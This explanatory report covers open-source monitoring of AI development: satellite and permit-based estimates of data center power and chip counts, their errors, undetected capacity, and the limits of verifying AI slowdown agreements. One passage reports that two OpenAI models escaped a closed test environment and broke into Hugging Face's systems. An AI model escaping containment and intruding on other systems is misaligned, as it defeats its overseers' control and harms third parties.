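# Can open-source monitoring of AI development survive cheap AI-enabled deception?

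## What open-source monitoring of AI development is

Open-source monitoring of AI development means using information that outsiders can lawfully get to work out what a company or country is doing in artificial intelligence. Analysts measure data centers on satellite photographs, read building permits and trade records, collect what companies tell their investors, and test released models. Most want to know how much computing capacity a developer has, because training and running advanced models takes very large numbers of specialized chips.

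Interest in the practice has grown partly because the United States and China treat AI as a strategic competition, and each wants to know how far along the other is. It has also grown because, since the summer of 2026, leaders of several AI companies have called for a coordinated slowdown, which is hard to agree on if nobody can tell who is keeping to it. Over the same few years, generative AI has made it cheap to fake images, documents and online traces, the kinds of evidence that monitors use for much of their work.

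### The basic terms

*Open-source intelligence* is a conclusion that rests on information anyone can lawfully obtain or buy. For example, an analyst might find a data center's building permit in a county archive and infer from it how much power the site will use. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

*Commercial satellite imagery*, which private operators sell to any paying customer, is one of the main sources for open-source monitoring. In a typical example, the research group Epoch AI obtained an Airbus image, taken on September 26, 2025, of the data center that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI judged from the image that two of the buildings were probably in full operation (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025).

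Governments have sources that private analysts lack. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing, which it uses to check a treaty without the other side's help. An AI example would be an American spy satellite photographing a Chinese data center, or an intercept of the operators' phone calls. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, a 2019 article on nuclear monitoring by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, explains that the term comes from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow promised in their arms treaties not to interfere with each other's national technical means. The article also says they deliberately left the term undefined, which gave both sides some latitude about methods.

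Private satellites have since given outsiders some of these abilities. In a 2013 paper on checking treaties with public data, the physicists Christopher Stubbs of Harvard and Sidney Drell of Stanford called the new tools *public technical means*. Their great advantage is that analysts who use no classified data can share their work with allies and even adversaries, as Ulrich and colleagues point out, whereas a government that accuses a rival based on secret pictures may be unwilling to show them. The drawback is that the rival can buy the same commercial pictures and learn what they reveal. A newspaper that buys an image also lacks the protection of the Cold War promise of non-interference, which covered governments' own systems.

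*Monitoring* is collecting and interpreting evidence about what a rival is doing, such as counting the cooling units beside a data center every month. *Verification* is judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. In this example, that means judging whether the number of cooling units implies more chips than the agreement allows, and whether the excess is big enough to matter. Ulrich and colleagues say that only the states party to an agreement can verify compliance, because the judgment is a matter of policy as well as fact. But they expect private groups to influence it more and more. They cite the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, whose analysts found a North Korean missile factory using open sources and publicized it widely.

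The last two terms describe how those being monitored may respond. *Denial* is hiding something real so that monitors miss it, as when a developer installs its chips in an old factory and keeps the cooling equipment indoors. *Deception* is making monitors believe something false, for instance by leaking a forged contract for chips that nobody ordered. Generative tools help mainly with deception, because a fake file does not hide a real building unless it replaces the genuine image before the analyst sees it.

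### Why AI development leaves traces

Frontier AI development is harder to keep secret than a small software project because it needs so much hardware. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data center uses about as much electricity as a million American homes and typically costs around $30 billion. The sites it has tracked took between one and 3.6 years to reach that size from the start of construction, which gives observers plenty of time to photograph them. The chips also produce heat that the operator has to remove with chillers and cooling towers. This equipment is usually outdoors, and analysts can estimate the whole site's power from its size.

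Purchases leave evidence too, since few companies make advanced AI chips and the United States requires licenses for selling them to China. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, used this kind of evidence in public. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they could buy under license, because China was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. He may be right, but orders would also be low if Chinese companies were getting chips through smugglers or renting them abroad, and that same week the Commerce Department had moved to restrict their access to rented chips in overseas data centers. Bessent was also defending his own government's export policy when he made the estimate.

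Job advertisements also show what skills a laboratory is short of, and the author lists on research papers show who works there. Released models are the most direct evidence of what a developer can do. Anyone can question a public model, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough hardware can run it and test it at length. Neither kind of test shows how many chips the developer used to train the model or whether it is keeping back a better one.

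Some evidence comes out by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and gone to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. An outsider therefore had evidence of an incident at a leading laboratory before the laboratory understood what had happened.

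It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. From above, a building full of chips looks much the same whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better training methods aren't visible at all, and they matter a great deal right now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, attributes the sharp acceleration of AI since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI systems' growing ability to help build their successors.

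### Who is watching

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public database of large AI data centers. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Together they held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The group planned to cover other countries later. Starting with the United States made sense because the group relies on permits as well as images, and American permits are often public. For the same reason, open-source monitoring probably works best there.

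The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, has published estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals for decades. Its work is perhaps the nearest model for a public count of AI capacity, and two of its staff helped write the 2019 article on public technical means. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, sells estimates of chip shipments and data center construction to investors and companies. Its customers pay for accuracy, but outsiders can't always see how it reached a figure. Journalists rely more on people, such as employees who talk to them, officials who brief them, and occasionally someone who gives them a document.

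Governments use open-source material alongside their other means of monitoring. In 2018, the US agency that analyzes satellite imagery for the military and the intelligence services set up a partnership with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations system, employs its own image analysts and has used satellite images in its reports on North Korea. No comparable body inspects AI data centers.

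### Estimating and checking

Open-source monitors estimate a rival's program, including how many chips it has, how fast it is building, and how far behind it is. They also check whether somebody is complying with a rule. Both jobs can use the same photograph, but checking compliance requires much more evidence from it.

Suppose analysts put a rival's capacity at 90,000 H100-equivalents, give or take 20 percent. That is good enough for a minister who wants to know whether the rival is in the race. But if an agreement forbids anyone to have more than 100,000, the estimate doesn't settle whether the rival is cheating, because the true figure could be anywhere from 72,000 to 108,000.

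Monitors checking the rule can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is evidence of a violation that did not happen, and a *missed violation* is a real one that monitoring does not reveal. Better evidence can reduce both, but with evidence of a given quality, reducing one increases the other. If the monitors in the example raise the alarm whenever the top of their range passes 100,000, they will accuse a party that they estimate at 84,000 and that may be well inside the limit. If they wait until the bottom of the range passes 100,000, they will not raise the alarm until their estimate reaches 125,000, so a cheater can build a quarter more than the agreement allows.

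Both mistakes do harm. If monitors miss a violation, the honest party keeps holding back while its rival does not. A false alarm can wreck an agreement that everyone was keeping and ruin the group that raised it. Ulrich and colleagues consider publishing faulty conclusions the biggest risk for private monitors. A cheater may try to make monitors miss a violation, while someone who wants the agreement to fail, perhaps a third country, may try to cause a false alarm.

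Something like a real case has already arisen over a rule that a company set for itself. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a system reaches the "critical" risk tier in its safety policy. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts told *Fortune* that the company may have crossed that line. Nolan adds that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The experts knew a fair amount about the incident, much of it from OpenAI's own disclosure, but they still couldn't tell whether the company had crossed the line.

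### The agreements of December 2026

As of December 2026 there are several proposals for restraining AI development and a few limited agreements. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones to the extent that compliance can be verified. His November outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds risk assessments, audits and speed limits on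 AI that improves itself. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House's account in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese side's in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On November 20 Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

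None of this gives a satellite analyst a number to check. Outsiders can't see whether an officer approved a strike that a machine recommended. The idea of pacing is still too vague to test. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that the industry hasn't settled whether pacing would apply to what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, or how they divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones. They describe the science of verification as nascent. Political agreement is not much closer: Trump had indicated by mid-September that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks the Chinese position may shift if Chinese companies start to see catastrophic risks in their own models. Open sources would matter most if governments agreed on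 a compute threshold, an amount of computing capacity above which AI development is banned or regulated, because large amounts of capacity are what outsiders can see best.

It is unclear whether open-source analysts can still trust what they see. In 2019, when a convincing forgery still took some skill, Ulrich and colleagues worried that open data would bring in spurious information and that there might soon be more noise than signal. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be hard to obtain if the claim were false. When a leaked contract is easy to fake, even a real one is weaker evidence. Weekly images of a cooling plant from three companies' satellites, however, may be about as strong evidence as before. But images aren't always more trustworthy than documents, because a forger can alter a satellite image before it reaches the analyst, and a reporter can check a building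 permit with the office that issued it. For each kind of evidence, the question is how much easy fabrication has weakened it and whether it can still support a claim about a rival's AI program.

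## Estimating a data center's size from outside

An analyst estimating how many AI chips a rival has usually starts with the cooling equipment outside its data centers. The capacity of that equipment roughly limits how many chips can run inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the steps and formulas, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and see where it might go wrong.

### Finding the site

Analysts usually need a rough location before they search satellite images for a data center. Epoch AI gets one from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other groups' databases. Its researchers had read, for example, that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked over the county on Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.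 While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

The Mississippi search was quick partly because Amazon puts up very similar buildings in different places. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by an imagery analyst who also annotated images for Epoch AI, describes finding sites without a tip as harder, because many large data centers look too generic from above to recognize. Finding a site therefore depends heavily on someone having mentioned it, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

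Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites take frequent, free images at ten meters per pixel, which show when a builder clears the land and when the roofs go on. Counting fans requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and recent images that sharp usually cost money. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

Three kinds of equipment together distinguish an AI data center from a factory or a warehouse. Cooling units stand around the building or on its roof and look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of identical boxes without visible fans. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is normally an open gray lot full of metal frames, but Chinese operators often put a building over it, so only the cables show. A big flat building with only trucks and loading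 bays around it is probably a warehouse.

### From fans to megawatts

The analyst next counts the cooling units and identifies their type. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that blows outside air over coils. From above, it looks like a long box with a grid of small fans. The chillers at OpenAI's Abilene site have 24 fans each. A cooling tower removes a lot of heat by letting some of its water evaporate. It has only a few fans, each several meters across.

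Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. For each type of unit, the model predicts how much heat the unit can remove from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space it takes up. The group then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the cooling plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is somewhat larger than the IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment alone uses. A second formula gives the power that the whole site can draw:

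Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Without other evidence, the group assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Confusing total power with IT power therefore leads to an error of 20 to 40 percent, and companies don't always say which one they are announcing.

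Permits give a partial check on the result. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application usually gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often buy enough backup capacity to cover the site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less, so an analyst who judged their size by their generators would underestimate it.

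### From megawatts to chips

IT power converts into a number of chips as follows:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)

Server power per chip is one AI chip's share of the power used by everything in its server, including the ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

Suppose an analyst has estimated 100 MW of IT power at a site full of Nvidia H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws up to about 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives about 1.45 kW per chip, so the site would hold about 69,000 chips. Power estimates made this way are normally wrong by as much as a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so the true number could be anywhere from 49,000 to 96,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, its record of the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI,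 gives a similar figure for power per chip. It lists 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, or 1.39 kW each.

The last step puts different chips on one scale:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number in brackets is an H100's theoretical peak in 8-bit calculations per second. In the example each chip counts as one, so the site has 69,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips count for more and do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 127,000 H100-equivalents on 103 MW in the first building, which uses Nvidia's later B200s. That is about 123,000 per 100 MW, compared with 72,000 in Memphis in 2024. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could be off by a factor of 1.7, and the range of 49,000 to 96,000 doesn't allow for this.

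Nobody can see the chips from above, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from who owned which chips at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. For a Microsoft site that started up by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes the chips are B200s. Some of its ownership figures come from its own study of data centers, and Epoch says it excludes those to avoid circular reasoning. The inference is reasonable for a company whose purchases are fairly well known, but it would be much weaker for one that buys through smugglers.

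Even a published chip count can mislead. Nvidia's GB200 is a package that contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry often say "GB200" when they mean one B200. Taking the term literally in those cases doubles the estimate. A power figure can sometimes show which meaning is intended. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has reported "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" on about 210 MW at its second Memphis site. That is 1.9 kW per chip if there are 110,000 chips, which is plausible for a chip and its share of the server, but about 0.95 kW if there are 220,000, which is less than a single B200 can draw.

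### How accurate the estimates are

According to Epoch AI, manufacturers' specifications imply that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or half what the cooling model predicts, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on the conditions in which the operator runs it. The errors Epoch AI has found are smaller. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the group counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

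Elsewhere the group compared the model with less certain references, such as an IT power figure calculated from a known number of chips. The results fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. The model is probably slightly less accurate than this range suggests, because the group had adjusted it after seeing some larger errors, partly to fit the same reference data. The group's more cautious estimate is that 80 percent of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It doesn't say how large the errors are in the other 20 percent.

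Abilene is unusually well documented. Epoch AI found six sources for the site's power, including reports of its capacity and Epoch's own calculations from cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips there, said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW between them. That is 103 MW each, exactly the IT power that the site's developer, Crusoe, had given earlier. The match suggests that the companies are consistent with one another, but it is weak evidence about the cooling model, because both figures came from firms working on the same project.

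A better test is Colossus 2, the second Memphis site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 2025, enough to support about 200 MW. The 210 MW in SpaceX's later filing was "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the AI servers. Adding the usual overhead gives 239 MW of IT power, so the estimate from the image was 5 to 16 percent low, depending on which figure is the right comparison. Epoch AI has updated the page since SpaceX filed, so the test wasn't completely blind, but it is the closest thing to a blind test.

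SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a registration statement from June 2026, lists "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power" for the two Memphis sites together. Epoch AI estimated about 830 MW of server power at the second site that month. Its estimate of 340 MW of IT power at the first site converts to about 300 MW of server power, which brings its total to about 1,130 MW, or 13 percent more than SpaceX's figure. The gap may be an error, or SpaceX may have written the sentence before it finished an expansion.

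Satellite images were especially useful when Musk was claiming more capacity than he had built. In January 2026, they showed about 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2, for which he was claiming a gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site probably didn't pass a gigawatt of total power until around June.

Forecasts have been less reliable. In November 2025 Epoch AI itself expected Colossus 2 to reach that size in February 2026. It expected the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic, to do so in January, but later recorded that this happened in about March. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin was even harder to predict. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the site would draw 3.3 GW by late 2027 with four buildings,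 though the group described this projection as more speculative than its others. Microsoft then changed the design. An image from May 2026 showed ground prepared for nine further buildings in place of the original plan, and the group now expects the site to have about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028.

All these figures are for a site's maximum capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Judging whether a finished building is running at all also takes some guesswork. In March 2026, the third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete but had fewer cars outside than the first two, so Epoch AI guessed that they were still starting up. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, about the capacity of the first two buildings, which suggests that the guess was right.

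### When the cooling misleads

Epoch AI's worst published error was at Fairwater. Its researchers mistook the big fans beside the first building for cooling towers, and their cooling tower model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air past sealed pipes and evaporate no water.

Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) makes the mistake easy to understand. It describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (about six meters) across, which cool water in a closed loop that needs filling only once. From above they look much like the fans on a cooling tower, but they remove far less heat. Each fan at Fairwater probably provides a little over 2 MW of cooling, compared with about 15 MW for each of Google's slightly smaller fans in Omaha. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists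 369 MW of IT power for the building, and CRN's *Microsoft Unveils 'World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter,' President Brad Smith Says* lists a capacity of 337.6 MW. The first estimate was therefore about four times too high.

The group caught this error because the answer was absurd. If the wrong model had given 600 MW, the researchers might well have believed it, and they would have little other evidence for a building of unfamiliar design in a country without public permits. For Fairwater, the group no longer lists its cooling model as a source and relies on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and what it knows about chips.

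Amazon's standard building poses a different problem because it has no obvious cooling fans outside. The chips are cooled directly with air, and one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. For now, though, the blind spot is large, because Amazon's New Carlisle site has an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power, the second most of any site in the group's database.

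For that site the group has to use other clues. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the start of operations mostly from the roofs, assuming that a building goes into service about five months after its roof is complete, and then checks whether the backup generators look finished. Trade and permit records help too. The power estimate for 14 future buildings comes from an air quality permit of May 2026. The best confirmation of the chip count came in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fitted the seven buildings that the group believed to be in use. But he had good reason to advertise that number, and an operator who wanted to hide the site's size would have kept quiet.

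### Checking announcements against pictures

Satellite images are better at showing whether a company has built what it says it has. The Federation of American Scientists tested this at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna Data Centers announced in October 2024 that it was building a 100 MW site there with 20 halls. It expected to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre*).

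The evidence supported the first claim. Khazna said on October 15 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the site's outline and a dark strip of disturbed earth that turned out to be the start of a road.

In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, as MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* also reported. An image from April 3 showed that the builders had not laid all the foundations. That image alone isn't conclusive, because Khazna made its statement 18 days later. The later images are stronger evidence. In late May and June the builders were still putting pale slabs, probably concrete, over the dark base layer. In August the steel was only approaching completion, and the eastern end of the main building still had bare foundations.

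The Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies tend to be optimistic early in a project, partly for publicity, though it allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April Khazna had already moved the date for the first phase to December 2026, which fits the usual 18 to 30 months for a data center. Whatever the reason for the April statement, an analyst who dated the site from the company's announcements would have been off by more than a year, as freely available pictures showed.

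The Federation's second case was Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more visible equipment. The local utility had marked two substations on a Google Earth image, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A third substation, which appeared later, was about the same size as the planned one, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI had asked for 150 MW. According to the same study, Epoch AI's power estimates for the site ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, a wide range around the published 300 MW. A year later Anthropic, which had just agreed to rent the site, said the site had over 220,000 chips and a capacity of more than 300 MW, compared with 340 MW in Epoch AI's record.

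The local dispute was about gas turbines, which xAI had installed to avoid waiting for the grid. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, while Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines* dates the company's application to January 2025. By April 2025, the site had 35 turbines, as shown in pictures taken from an airplane for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group. A satellite could also have shown them, since their round exhaust stacks are easy to see from above.

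The Federation calls this a clear violation. But Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that county officials maintained the turbines needed no permit, despite a longstanding federal policy requiring one. The photographs showed how many turbines there were, but couldn't settle whether they needed permits.

In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that xAI was complying and had responded to complaints, but according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, the company removed the extra turbines only after it had its permit. Analysts also had to look beyond Memphis to count all of the company's turbines, because xAI was installing more across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to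 power Colossus 2.

### What thermal images add

An ordinary satellite photograph records reflected sunlight, so it shows a turbine but usually not whether the turbine is running. A thermal image can show this because it records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. In Memphis, local officials had said that xAI was running only 15 of its turbines, but thermal images showed nearly all 35 running, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). In 2026, Floodlight's thermal drone footage also showed turbines running in Southaven.

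Heat can show when a finished data center building goes into service. Without it, Epoch AI has to infer this from roofs, parked cars and company statements. The energy data company SynMax reports in its *Vulcan Weekly Research* that it used a thermal drone survey to confirm that the first two units at Abilene were operating. A drone has to fly close to the site, which may be possible in Texas but probably isn't at a sensitive site in China.

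Satellites can observe sites that drones can't reach, but until recently their thermal images were too coarse for this work. The British company SatVu sells images at 3.5 meters per pixel. It says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that it can tell when a site goes live and which substations and chillers are under load. This is advertising and gives no figures for how often the readings are right. SatVu also had no working satellite at the time. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the sample image came from HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed. HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, and the *SatVu* page on UP42, an image marketplace, now advertises the data with a picture of a data center in Abilene.

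Even the new images are about twelve times coarser than the best photographs that analysts use to count fans, so a small chiller may fill only a few pixels. The images map surface temperature, and to convert that to megawatts, an analyst has to make assumptions about the wind, the outside air and the fan speed. Nobody has published an error rate for this conversion comparable to the one Epoch AI published for cooling equipment. An operator might also fake the heat. The safest use of the images is probably for comparisons, such as between two identical buildings on the same night, or one building before and after its announced opening. Those comparisons would help most at sites like Amazon's, where the cooling equipment is of little use for estimating size.

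Heat doesn't reveal what the chips are doing either. SatVu published a sample image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, to show investors how well it could monitor the AI boom.

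## AI capacity that open sources miss

Every estimate in the previous section began with a site that somebody had already found. A government that wants to break an agreement will try to keep its sites from being found, and it may not need to forge anything. It can put its chips where analysts aren't looking and say nothing about them. If this denial works, analysts have nothing to examine, whereas fabrication leaves them a forged image or contract to check for mistakes.

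It is also harder to show that a country has no secret data centers than to show that it has one. One sharp photograph of chillers, generators and a substation is good evidence that a data center exists, but no photograph shows that there are no others. A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found a site if there had been one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has a secret data center, and a search finds nothing. If the search would find such a site nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If it would find one only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 15 percent. Analysts therefore need to know how often they miss sites, which is hard to measure because they can count only the missed sites they later find.

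### How much analysts have found

Epoch AI measures its database's coverage by comparing the capacity of the sites in it with its estimate of all the AI computing capacity that chipmakers have sold. On December 3, 2026, it put coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The figure was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Coverage has roughly tripled in a year, but Epoch AI's interval implies that 21 to 70 percent of the world's AI capacity is still at sites outside the database.

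Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. The group leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, focuses on the largest ones, and has done most of its work in the United States. It says that data centers under 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity, and that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumor or existing database mentions them. The 46 percent is only what one research group has cataloged, and a government with more money and analysts could find more. Still, the gap helps a cheater, because an undeclared site doesn't stand out when about half of ordinary capacity is also missing from the list.

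Sales records give a higher figure. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July paper from the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and find a known owner for 15.7 million out of 20.2 million. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers that Epoch AI counts as one group, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

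The bound isn't very reassuring. The figures seem to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes Google's five million H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of the world total. A million H100-equivalents is about what OpenAI's Abilene site would hold if all eight buildings matched the first, so the bound rules out only secret projects larger than one of the world's largest data centers. The estimates also stop at the end of 2025, and chipmakers have sold many chips since.

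Even the 15.7 million is an estimate that Epoch AI built from chipmakers' revenue, not a count of chips in buildings. Nvidia, for example, has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, using financial analysts' estimates and the companies' reported capital spending. This method is sensible for working out which company has the most chips, but it can't show whether 100,000 of them have gone missing. The 90 percent interval for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the figures also don't show which country the chips are in.

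The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the American cloud giants, but a secret project would need far fewer chips than it would take to close that gap.

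### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether monitoring would still work if breaking an agreement took fewer and fewer chips. They divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored facilities, ensuring new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Inspectors can keep checking the chips they know about, however few a violation takes, but a smaller number of undeclared chips fits in a smaller building, which is harder to find.

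By one estimate, detection is mostly reliable above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding the site. A data center of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but it fits into about 2,000 square meters, less than a typical warehouse. Buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of the rest. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

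As data centers shrink below 10 MW, they soon look ordinary. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes largely from one image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It is software that learns to tell data centers from other buildings in pictures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

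These results are less precise than they look. Four misses out of four are statistically compatible with a program that would find up to about half of all small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites were in the sample. If there were 30, finding all of them would still be compatible with a program that misses one large site in ten. They also don't say how often the program wrongly flagged other buildings as data centers, which matters a great deal in a wide search. Clymer could only use data centers that were already known, so the test doesn't show how well the program would find sites whose owners are hiding them.

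Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the limit rests on a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at about 10,000 H100-equivalents but doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. A more thorough search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

The amount of computing a site can do without being noticed will also grow, because whether observers notice a site depends on its power use and heat, and newer chips do more calculations per watt.

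### Searching a whole country

A program that does well on a small set of pictures can still produce too many false leads when analysts use it to search a country. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of a million buildings, they have 1,000 innocent sites to check. If the country has one hidden data center and the program finds it, each site on the list has only about a one in a thousand chance of being the right one.

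The Federation of American Scientists says that a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so checking every site once with a new image would cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. A government could easily afford that, but most think tanks couldn't.

If a second test cleared 99 percent of the innocent buildings on the list, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only ten innocent buildings would be left. Electricity records could serve as a second test, because data centers draw power steadily day and night and most commercial buildings don't. But paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, a cheater can generate its own electricity, and outsiders normally can't get the records without the utility's help. Thermal images don't require the utility's help. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms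 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, though a cold-storage warehouse might do the same.

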